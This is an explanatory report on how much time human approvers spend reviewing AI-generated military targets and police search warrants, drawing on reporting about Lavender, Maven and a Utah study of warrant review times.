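# Review time and information overload in the approval of automated force

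## What an approver of automated force has to decide

Armed forces and police services use software to help decide whom or what to act against. The software sifts satellite images, phone records, camera feeds or emergency calls and produces a recommendation, such as to strike a building, search a flat or send armed officers to an address. Often a person, called the approver, has to agree before anyone uses force. Each recommendation has an evidence file, which contains everything the approver could consult about it, from raw images and intercepted messages to analysts' reports. The approver usually starts from a summary of that file, which may be a page of text or little more than a score.

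Governments present human approval as the main safeguard. A Pentagon official quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report of June 2026, said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But witnesses at a congressional hearing that September said human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Much depends on what the approver can find out before deciding, and how quickly they must decide.

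### One recommendation, from detection to approval

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war, follows an invented case in enough detail to show who sees what. Airwars made up the people and simplified the process, but says advanced militaries already use the kinds of software in the story.

An army is watching a town across the border. Its software compares satellite images and in one month marks twelve sites of unusual activity, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Other software logs every phone that enters the area, dozens of visits a day. One of these visits raises an alert, and the analyst on shift is the first person to become involved.

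The phone sends a text message. The analyst has the original and a machine translation, but does not speak the dialect and cannot reach the duty translator. The translation contains the words "launching soon", which set off an emergency protocol. Registration records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A scoring program rates residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army. Christo's score is 7, the cut-off.

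The rules require the analyst to review the evidence behind the score before confirming it. Because of the emergency, the analyst has three minutes (a figure from the story, not a measurement). The file holds social media posts, a list of contacts, six phone calls to members of the opposing army and three camera sightings near one of its bases. The analyst scrolls through translated captions, skips the rest and confirms. The system writes a report for unit command, which signs off quickly and sends a drone. The drone's video shows four people loading boxes into trucks, and software labels the people military-aged males based on their size and gait. Next comes an urgent recommendation to strike before the convoy leaves.

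The commander now has a name, a rating, a text message about a launch, and video that seems to fit. Unless someone wrote it in the report, the commander does not know that no speaker of the dialect read the message, that a rating one point lower would have cleared Christo, or that the analyst left part of the file unopened. Someone earlier in the chain could see each of these facts.

### The questions a review must answer

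A review is substantive if the approver would usually refuse a recommendation that the evidence does not support. To meet that standard, the approver needs answers to six questions.

1. *Is this the right person or object?* A registration record links Christo to a phone. It does not establish who was carrying the phone that day.
2. *How old is the information?* Buildings change use and people move. Some targeting experts, according to NDTV, hope for automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps, which would pass anomalies to a person.
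3. *What speaks against it?* This covers contrary evidence and also missing evidence, such as a translation that nobody checked.
4. *Who else would be harmed?* The answer can lie just outside the frame. The Pentagon is investigating a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children; the school stood beside a naval base.
5. *Does the law allow it?* In war the target must be a lawful one, and the expected civilian harm must not be excessive against the expected military advantage. Police need legal authority for the search or the force, for instance a warrant or an immediate danger to life.
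6. *Can it wait?* If an hour's delay costs little, doubt about any of the other answers is a reason to take the hour.

The third question is the easiest to leave out because it seems unnecessary when the case is strong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a night and day of fighting in Afghanistan in 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised fire, it went to the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No machine had recommended anything, but a summary of the evidence for firing would have looked excellent whether or not the location was right. Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence when each observer already expects to see the enemy, as may have happened here. Ramos thinks software that combined the feeds and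 flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he wants a person to keep making the decision.

The sixth question can mislead an approver when the claim of urgency is itself unreliable. In the Airwars story, the urgency comes from the phrase "launching soon", a machine translation that no one could verify. The deadline for checking everything else in the file therefore depended on its least reliable item. An approver who is told that a case is urgent should ask what evidence supports that claim.

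### Four clocks

Reports about speed in targeting use "time" to mean at least four things. Suppose a drone detects a truck at 09:00, and the truck will leave at 10:00. The commander opens the case at 09:40, spends two and a half of the next four minutes on the radio about another matter, and approves the strike at 09:44. The strike lands at 09:50.

| Clock | Starts | Stops | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
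| Detection to strike | A sensor picks up the target | The weapon lands | 50 minutes |
| Opportunity | The target comes within reach | It leaves, hides or attacks | 60 minutes |
| Review time | The approver opens the case | The approver decides | 4 minutes |
| Reading time | The approver attends to the evidence | Attention goes elsewhere | 1.5 minutes |

An official could truthfully report that the process took 50 minutes, but that wouldn't help anyone judge whether 90 seconds of reading was enough. In the example, the strike came six minutes after approval, so the commander could have kept reading until 09:54 and still caught the truck.

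Armies aim to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it. According to unpublished US targeting doctrine from April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed for the report on NDTV, AI is expected to reduce this "sensor to shooter cycle". This need not leave the approver with less time. If software saves half an hour of collating, the commander could spend some of it on the file, depending on choices about staffing and tempo. The figures of about 20 seconds per target reported from Gaza and three minutes per search warrant are review times. They are only an upper limit on reading time, since an approver may do something else while a case is open.

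### Planned targets, sudden targets and automatic defence

How much time an approver can have depends first on the kind of target. US doctrine uses the term "deliberate targeting" for targets that planners prepare before the operation, often days ahead, such as a bridge, an arms depot or a headquarters. Analysts can build the file, lawyers can read it, and someone can send it back with questions. The police equivalent is a search planned for the following week. If the review of a planned target lasts seconds, it is because the organisation has allotted too few people or too little time.

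"Dynamic targeting" deals with targets that turn up during operations, like Christo's convoy or, for police, an alert about a gunman. Here the opportunity to act may close, but it closes at a particular moment for a particular reason, and many of these targets will turn up again. A convoy that a drone can follow is less urgent than one about to disappear into a tunnel.

Defence against incoming weapons leaves no time for anyone to review a case file. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a paper from the US policy group ARI, reports that systems that protect a vehicle from rockets react in milliseconds, and those that shoot down mortar rounds fire within seconds of radar detection. A person therefore has to exercise judgment earlier, when deciding whether to switch the system on, where, and against which kinds of object.

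The American rules reflect this split. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only targets an operator has selected. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons select and engage targets themselves, but an operator can override them. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack are exempt from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, but only when used against materiel, not people.

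The boundary can fail in practice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a crewed British Tornado jet after the system classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The first of the six questions, whether this is the right object, mattered as much here as in any planned strike. But the operator, who in ARI's words "functioned as a witness", had less than ten seconds from detection to impact to consider it.

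### Too much information, and too much trust

For planned and sudden targets, the approver has some time to read, and more evidence can improve a bad review up to a point. In *Human Information Processing* (1967), the psychologists Schroder, Driver and Streufert proposed that the complexity of people's thinking follows an upside-down U, rising as their surroundings give them more to think about, then peaking and falling. Later reviews of the research, notably Eppler and Mengis's *The Concept of Information Overload* (2004), apply the same curve to the quality of decisions, which improves with more information until the person can no longer process it. The falling side of the curve, where more information makes decisions worse, is information overload.

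The curve falls instead of flattening because ignoring surplus information takes work. An approver who reads 240 words a minute needs 25 minutes to read a 6,000-word file. With only four minutes, the approver can read 960 words, or 16 percent of the file, and has to choose which 16 percent before knowing what the rest contains. Every page added to the file makes that choice harder and increases the chance that the one contrary item is left unread.

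The curve describes a general pattern and cannot be used to set a page limit, because its peak depends on the person, the task, the time available and the layout of the material. The studies that Eppler and Mengis reviewed also came from management, accounting, marketing and information systems, which differ greatly from the approval of strikes. The studies give good reason to expect overload in a hurried review, but they do not show how to calculate where it begins.

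An overloaded approver still has to decide, and the machine's conclusion is the quickest thing to consult. ARI defines automation bias as the tendency of operators "to trust machine outputs uncritically", and adds that it increases as operators have less time. The term covers both accepting a wrong output without checking it, as when an analyst confirms a score of seven after a glance at some captions, and missing something because the machine did not flag it, such as a family in the building next door. Overload and automation bias often occur together, but they are separate problems, since an approver can be overloaded by a file with no machine involved, or have an hour to spare and still accept a score without checking it.

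### What the rules say about time

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept this wording, which CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called a centrepiece of the US position in talks at the United Nations. The Arms Control Association objected that the revision again left "appropriate levels" unexplained.

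The Directive's policy section sets no minimum review time in seconds or minutes. It requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a timeframe that fits the intentions of its commander and operator, or else stop or get further input, but this does not limit how quickly a person may approve the use of force. The nearest comparable rule in international law, Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, but it also gives no duration.

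The Directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only writes recommendations for a person arguably falls outside it. It binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* pointed out that the Directive does not apply to the CIA, and that no government-wide policy covered such systems in law enforcement or border control.

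The text may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September 2026, and no new version appears to have come out by early October. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the text's terms rather than replacing them. The unpublished targeting doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would be a larger change than any new definition, because a strike would go ahead if the human did nothing, instead of waiting for approval.

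ARI proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to defence against incoming munitions. ARI bases the five-second figure on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. The drivers need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of the situation and gain little after seven, but these findings concern noticing what is on the road. Someone reading 240 words a minute can read only 20 words in five seconds. The minimum would help by preventing reflexive approval, but it would not give the approver enough time for the six questions.

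More time would also not be enough if the approver had nothing to read. ARI describes a hypothetical naval officer whose console shows a confidence score of 94 percent for an approaching boat. She has time to read the score but not to ask what the other six percent contains, so she cannot judge the case. The analyst in the Airwars story has a file of posts, contacts, calls and camera sightings, and leaves part of it unread. Sending the officer a file like that would not help her, because she would still have only seconds to read it.

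## How long military approvers spend on each target

The best-known review time for a military approver is 20 seconds. This is one Israeli intelligence officer's estimate of how long he spent checking each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant during the Gaza war. American approvers work with a platform called the Maven Smart System, but the public data on it covers the number of targets and staff, not the time spent on each case.

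### Six officers and a list of 37,000 names

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that the Israeli magazine published that April with its sister site Local Call. The reporters interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets for assassination. Not all of them objected to it. One argued that an officer's time was worth spending only on senior commanders. The officer who gave the 20-second figure, whom the magazine calls B., said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

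According to these officers, Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for people with similar characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated nearly everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The army chose a cut-off, and people rated above it became potential targets. Four of the six said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. B. said this was the peak and that the number changed with the cut-off. The figure counts people Lavender marked, not approvals or deaths.

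In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to target a person at home had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior militant, find his address and contact details, and establish when he was home. That was feasible for a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone.

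The officers' accounts differ on how long this lasted. One said that mass strikes on junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another said the list expanded greatly a few weeks into the war, when ground forces entered Gaza. The article's sources said that by the time it was published, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes. The 20-second figure therefore describes reviews of low-ranking suspects early in the war and should not be read as the army's usual review time.

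### What B. checked

B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage", reviewed dozens every day, and added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. He said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one, which suggests that he listened to a recording. Earlier in the war he and his colleagues had done further checks, but they dropped them as they came to rely on the system.

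*Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, +972 Magazine's follow-up to the investigation, attributes the 20-second estimate to "intelligence officers", but the original attributes it to only one, B. Other officers supported B.'s account of how little the check involved, but that is not independent confirmation of the duration.

The question B. asked matters more than the time he spent on it. The sources said Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. According to B., the most common mistake occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. These men would all pass a check that the target was male. If B. had spent 20 minutes on that check, he would still have approved the same wrong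 men. It covered a small part of the first of the six questions, whether this is the right person, and none of the other five.

The officers knew that the system made mistakes. If the sample's 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were outside the group the army meant to target. This estimate is uncertain. If the sample had 300 people, for example, chance alone would leave the true rate anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent. The cut-off also changed. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower ratings. Mistakes were probably more common among them. The sample tested for affiliation with Hamas, a term the officers said had no fixed boundary. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers.

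The officers described pressure to produce more targets. B. said superiors shouted at them to bring more, and another officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. B.'s workload does not explain why the check was so short. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes. At five minutes each, they would take five hours, which still fits into a shift, though B. presumably had other duties.

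### Between the check and the bomb

B.'s approval was subject to an examination of collateral damage (the expected harm to civilians) before a bomb could be released. Officers also entered the names into tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a person came home.

The army set in advance how many civilians it would accept killing for each junior suspect. One source put this limit at 15 and another at 20. B. said it was 15 in the first week, fell to five, and then rose again. The approver therefore compared an estimate of civilian deaths with a fixed limit instead of weighing each case afresh.

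Software estimated how many people were in a house, according to the later part of the investigation, which the website Transcend reposted. It took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If half the neighbourhood was thought to have left, a house of ten people counted as five. To save time, the army did not watch the house to see who was there. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

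None of the officers said how long this second examination took. People may have spent well over 20 seconds on each strike in total, but the second examination concerned the target's neighbours and relatives, so it would not have revealed that the target was a civilian using a militant's old phone.

The same part of the investigation describes a case in which officers had plenty of time. They learned that a target was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house seven hours later, at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved elsewhere with his family, but two other families with children were in the building. Checking his location again shortly before the strike might have shown that he had gone, and one source said that officers sometimes rechecked locations.

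### What the Israeli army says

The army's most detailed reply appears in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The army called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It made these points:

- It does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and does not contain a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack.
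- Analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the further restrictions in army directives.
- Members of an organised armed group, and people taking a direct part in hostilities, are lawful targets. The army's legal policy on this did not change during the war.
- Procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected collateral damage for each target, and the army does not carry out strikes when the expected damage would be excessive. Commanders judge this on the information available before the strike.
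- The army chooses munitions to suit the target and its surroundings. Most are precision-guided, and pilots can also release unguided ones with a high level of precision.
- Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians and uses them as human shields. The army directs its strikes only at military targets, tries to reduce harm to civilians, and examines exceptional incidents.
- There was no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

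The army told +972 Magazine much the same, describing its software as auxiliary tools that help officers incriminate a target. UPI (2024) reported that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended Lavender again a few days after the article appeared.

Parts of the two accounts can both be true, because the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. An army can require an independent examination of every target and still have officers who finish it in 20 seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on an international law blog, also finds the accounts partly compatible, and argues that the issue is whether anyone properly vets a target after the software's initial assessment. The army's reply does not settle this because it gives no review time, refusal rate or description of what material an analyst must open.

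The officers' and the army's accounts conflict on other points. The officers described fixed limits on civilian deaths for whole categories of target, but the army denied making such assessments by category. The army also denied having software that predicts whether someone is a militant, and on this point there is evidence that does not depend on anonymous officers. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military intelligence centre for data science and AI described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that the army had used the tool in May 2021. He also said that people make the final decisions. The lecture makes the army's denial of any predictive system hard to accept, though it does not show how long officers spent on each target in 2023.

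Later publications have not settled how long approvers spend on each target. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the unnamed sources' claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, argues more broadly that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Such flaws would make careful review more necessary, but the finding doesn't show how much careful review took place.

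The army has since told the Washington Post, in a statement carried by NZ Herald, that compiling more information effectively makes the targeting process more accurate and that its tools have reduced collateral damage. More information can improve a recommendation before it reaches the approver, but it can't help an approver who checks only whether the target is male.

### How a detection moves through Maven

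The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. The software company Palantir is its main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single screen on which users can go from seeing a possible target to ordering a strike on it.

The process starts with data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of the system in 2024. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around anything in the pictures that looks like a target, and analysts are responsible for validating its labels. A user can then select a detection and see which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, ranked by criteria such as time to strike, distance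 and fuel. After choosing one, the user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where the work is divided among several groups. The version of the software used there passes a case from intelligence analysts to the people who choose targets, then to the units that fire, and back to analysts who assess the damage. Along the way, soldiers have to filter the possible targets down to lawful ones and prioritize them, and the chain of command has to approve a request to strike.

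Several people may click to agree before a strike, but they are agreeing to different things. An analyst who confirms that a yellow box contains a truck has not approved bombing it. Identifying the truck may reasonably take two seconds, while deciding whether to bomb it may require hours of work on who is inside and where it is going. A review time for "Maven" therefore means little unless it refers to a particular step.

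Newer versions of Maven also include large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A former technology chief for Maven told Katrina Manson, the author of a book on the project, that these models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. The approver may then receive a conclusion based on more material than anyone could recheck. Even without language models, there is too much material for people to review in full. In 2022, a satellite company told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Software increasingly does much of the work of choosing what the approver sees.

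### Where the saved time comes from

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that before such software his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. At that ratio, a 100-minute case would include three minutes of analysis. If software cut the total to ten minutes, the analyst could still spend three minutes on analysis, because all the time saved could come from data gathering.

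But there is only so much data-gathering time to cut. An official at the US agency that produces intelligence from maps and images told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, the 100-minute case would now take two minutes. Even if gathering the data took no time, the analyst would have two minutes for analysis instead of three, unless software had also taken over some of the analysis.

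Cukor's percentages were a remark in an interview, not a measurement, and an army can handle more targets by working on many at once. The example also concerns analysts, whose work comes before the approver's. Still, the example shows why a tenfold gain might be harmless while a fiftyfold gain needs an explanation. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgment. It gives figures for speed, but no error rates or review times to support the claim about judgment.

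### Goals, capacities and counts of strikes

The figures that people quote about Maven measure different things.

Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched in exercises the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is of team size, and her public account doesn't give error rates for either cell or the number of approvers among the 20.

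Army leaders hope that future units will be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour. One person making them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, while 20 people sharing them equally would have 72 seconds for each. The 1,000 include decisions to dismiss a target, and many false detections are probably easy to dismiss, which would leave more time for hard cases.

Manson reported that capacity had risen from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. At 5,000 a day, the whole operation would average one target about every 17 seconds. This interval is not comparable to B.'s 20 seconds, which is the time one person spent on one case, because many people can work in parallel.

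Manson also reported that a targeter was clicking "accept, accept, accept". This is closer to evidence about review because it describes someone at work. How worrying it is depends on what the targeter was accepting. Quickly confirming that a series of boxes contains trucks could be sensible, but approving a series of strikes at that pace would leave no time for the six questions.

The last count, from Iran, comes from an actual war. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in 2026, ten times as many as was possible before the system. Calculating the minutes per approval requires knowing how many approvers were on duty and how many of the targets they had vetted before the war. The table shows how much the result depends on these two unknowns. Its numbers of approvers are invented, and it assumes that they worked around the clock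 in shifts, did nothing else and handled one case at a time.

| Approvers on duty at any moment | If all 1,000 targets needed a first review that day | If 800 had already passed review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 minutes each | 14 minutes each |
| 10 | 14 minutes each | 72 minutes each |
| 50 | 72 minutes each | 6 hours each |

The same 1,000 strikes are consistent with a review time of three minutes or six hours. CSIS estimates that Maven now has about 80,000 users, but that figure doesn't help in choosing a row because it includes everyone with access to the platform, not just those who can approve a strike. The right-hand column assumes that the 800 older approvals needed no further attention, which is true only if nothing had changed at those targets.

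### Humans decide, but for how long?

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth have both answered concerns about Maven by saying that humans make the decisions. Their statements may well be accurate, and they address a real fear that software might choose and strike targets on its own. But they don't address how long the review takes, and B. was also a human making a decision.

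Critics of the Israeli army also stress the human role. The experts +972 Magazine interviewed for its follow-up emphasized that people had decided how to use Lavender and how many civilian deaths to accept, and that commanders should answer for those decisions. The two sides can agree that humans decide but still disagree about whether the approver's check had any value. Settling that disagreement would require knowing what approvers opened, how long they took and how often they refused.

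The Pentagon's investigation of the Minab school strike could provide such detail for one case. The investigators need to establish whether the target came from an old list entry and, if so, whether anyone rechecked it before the strike. They also need to establish whether Maven or any other AI tool helped to select, describe or check this target. US forces used Maven in the war, but that does not prove they used it here. Unless an inquiry answers both questions, the strike is not evidence that AI made the mistake or that an approver was rushed. An outdated entry would point to a different failure from the one B. described, because even an approver who had once studied the target for hours could still be wrong about what stood there on the day of the strike.

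### Records to ask for

An inspector, a court or a parliamentary committee could find out how long reviews really take. Much of the evidence may already exist, because software that passes a case from one person to the next can easily log the time of each handover. Averages supplied by the armed force are not enough, because a few very long reviews can hide hundreds of very short ones. An outsider should ask for the following records for each case, with secret details removed where necessary.

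1. A list of every step at which someone has to agree, with the question that person must answer and the rank of whoever can say yes. Without it, a quick check of a label can pass for the approval of a strike, or the reverse.
2. The times at which each approver opened the case and decided, together with a log of which parts of the evidence file they opened. If nobody opened the translation or the raw video, nobody checked it.
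3. The approvers on duty in each shift, the cases each handled, and their other tasks. This shows whether two cases were open at once and whether a four-minute review contained four minutes of attention.
4. All decisions, including refusals, requests for more information and cases that lapsed. A list of completed strikes leaves out the cases in which review made a difference.
5. The date on which someone first vetted each target and the date of the last check before the strike, with a note of what that check covered. For planned targets this matters more than the minutes spent on the final approval.
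6. Every change to the software's cut-off score and to the permitted number of civilian deaths, with the time and the name of the person who ordered it. An approver may work at a steady pace while the cases in the queue become weaker.
7. The time of the strike and the assessment of its results. The interval between approval and strike shows whether there was time for another look, and the assessment shows whether the approver had been right.

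Records of whom each strike killed may not exist. In earlier Gaza wars, Israeli intelligence checked after a strike on a person whether it had killed him and how many civilians had died with him. Officers in the Lavender investigation said the army dropped this check for junior suspects to save time, and often did not know whether the target was dead. Where the army skipped the check, even a complete log of review times could not show how many of the quick approvals were wrong.

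## How long judges and police reviewers spend on each case

Utah's courts use an electronic system that records, to the second, when a police officer submits a search warrant application, when a judge first opens it, when the judge decides, and when police carry out the search. An inspector would want the same kind of log from an army. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses nearly three years of the Utah records and is the largest study of warrant reviews so far.

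Most of the warrants begin with an application written by an officer rather than a machine recommendation. Many involve no force, such as those for a phone company's records. But in some applications, officers request permission to break into a home at night without knocking, which puts the judge in a position close to that of a military approver. The judge must approve or refuse force based on a written file, usually without meeting anyone involved, while an officer waits.

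In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, with a no-knock warrant broke down Breonna Taylor's door and shot her dead, although she was not a suspect in their investigation. The judge who approved the warrant signed five such warrants within twelve minutes, according to press reports cited in the study. Investigators later found that officers had lied under oath to get the warrant, and slower reading would probably not have exposed the lie. But a careful reader could have noticed that the application contained little or no evidence that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous or likely to destroy evidence, which were the possible grounds for entering without knocking.

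### What the Utah clock measures

An officer in Utah fills in a template with the suspected crime, the place to search, the items to look for, the officer's own experience and the facts of the case. The result is an affidavit, a statement made under oath. This statement, written by the officer who wants the search, is normally the only evidence the judge has.

The system alerts the judge on call by text message or email. The clock starts when the judge opens the affidavit. It stops when the judge refuses and gives a reason, or approves and sends back a warrant that the software has mostly filled in. The recorded time therefore includes reading, clicking, editing and any interruptions.

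The study covers 33,465 applications from more than 3,200 officers to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Its times, in minutes and seconds, were as follows.

| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Fastest quarter took at most | Median | Fastest three quarters took at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 1:37 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Refused | 2,195 | 2:33 | 4:15 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
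| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 1:31 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 1:41 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

Judges approved 93 percent of applications on first submission and 98 percent eventually, leaving aside those that officers withdrew. If withdrawals count as failures, the figures are 90 and 97 percent.

Utah judges took more than twice as long to refuse a warrant as to approve one, even though a single missing element is enough to refuse and a judge who approves should have checked them all. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open a case expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Some of the extra four minutes may also be spent typing, since judges have to explain refusals but not approvals.

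Julie Jonas, a law professor interviewed for CBS News' *How does a search warrant get approved?*, said judges are not required to spend a minimum amount of time reading an affidavit. The high approval rate for warrants did not surprise her, because she thinks judges tend to believe that the police have done their job.

### Short reviews before the software

The three-minute review predates electronic warrants and their on-screen queues. In 1980, researchers led by Richard Van Duizend sat in on 84 warrant proceedings in American cities. The median proceeding lasted two minutes and twelve seconds, according to the Utah study's summary of their 1985 book. The judges could question the officer in person, which may have made up for some of the reading they skipped.

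Earlier counts from Utah show how much measured review time depends on when timing starts. Techdirt's *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment* (2018) reported that judges had approved more than half of some 8,400 electronic warrants within ten minutes of the officer submitting the application. That measure included the time before the judge saw the application. A few months later, the state released data timed from when the judge opened the file. The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* reported that nearly 60 percent of approvals in that data took less than three minutes.

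The newspaper's later figures and those in the Utah study come from the same court system and overlap in time, so they don't confirm each other independently.

### Three minutes or twelve

The Utah judiciary disputes the study. In a statement reported in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said its own data show that judges spend "an average of approximately 12 minutes" on each warrant. It also said that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had chosen not to make the corrections it suggested.

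The twelve-minute and three-minute figures are compatible because the first is an average and the second is a median. Suppose a judge reviews ten warrants, spends three minutes on each of nine, and leaves the tenth open for 93 minutes while dealing with something else. The average is twelve minutes and the median is three. The Utah study's data have the same gap between average and median. The average fell from almost 23 minutes to about nine once the researchers removed 17 cases that had apparently stayed open for more than 60 hours. In the year of data that The Salt Lake Tribune examined, the average was about eight minutes, although most approvals took less than three.

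The median is a better guide than the average to the time spent on an ordinary case. The two are easily confused, and KSL itself described the study's three-minute median as an average.

The judiciary also complained that the data were inaccurate but did not specify the inaccuracies. Some judges had told the researchers that the software sometimes logged them out in the middle of a review. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded time would be too short. The researchers found no signs of this in the records, but they acknowledged that restarts might not be visible in the version they had. A great many reviews would have to be affected to change the median of 33,000 by much. The courts could settle the question by publishing their own distribution of review times, including the median.

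### Testing times against reading speed

Nobody knows how long a judge should spend on a warrant, as the researchers say repeatedly. They instead compared each review time with the length of the affidavit to calculate how fast the judge would have had to read to finish it.

Dividing the number of words in a file by the minutes between its opening and the judge's decision gives the speed needed to read it all. If that speed is faster than anyone reads, the judge did not read the whole file. Adults reading non-fiction average 238 words a minute, according to a review of 190 reading studies. Lawyers and judges probably read legal documents faster, and a person scanning a page for particular words can cover 600 words a minute or more. The researchers therefore tested speeds of 350, 450, 550 and 650 words a minute. Even at 650, a substantial share of approvals were too quick for the judge to have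 read the affidavit in full.

In one application, an officer asked for a warrant to enter at night without knocking, giving the reasons in nearly 2,700 words dense with facts. A judge approved it in 46 seconds, a rate of about 3,500 words a minute. Reading the file at ordinary speed takes more than eleven minutes, and even scanning it at 600 words a minute takes four and a half. In 46 seconds, an ordinary reader would get through about 180 words, or 7 percent of it. The researchers had excluded resubmitted applications from the group from which they drew this one, so the judge had not already refused an earlier version. They found nothing in the file that could justify such a quick approval.

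The median affidavit had 979 words, and reading it in the median approval time of 2 minutes 50 seconds would require about 345 words a minute. This is only a rough guide, because the median affidavit and the median time may come from different cases. A practised reader could read that fast, but would have almost no time left to think, check the address or edit the warrant. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude from the full comparison that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved.

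The test can prove that a judge did not read every word, but not that a judge who spent a long time on a review read anything. It also gives every word equal weight, although judges say some are more worth reading than others.

### Can a judge skip half the file?

Much of an affidavit is routine. About 188 words of the standard form appear in nearly every application, and most officers add a passage on their training and experience, which the researchers call the "hero statement". A judge who has seen hundreds of affidavits can reasonably skip to the facts.

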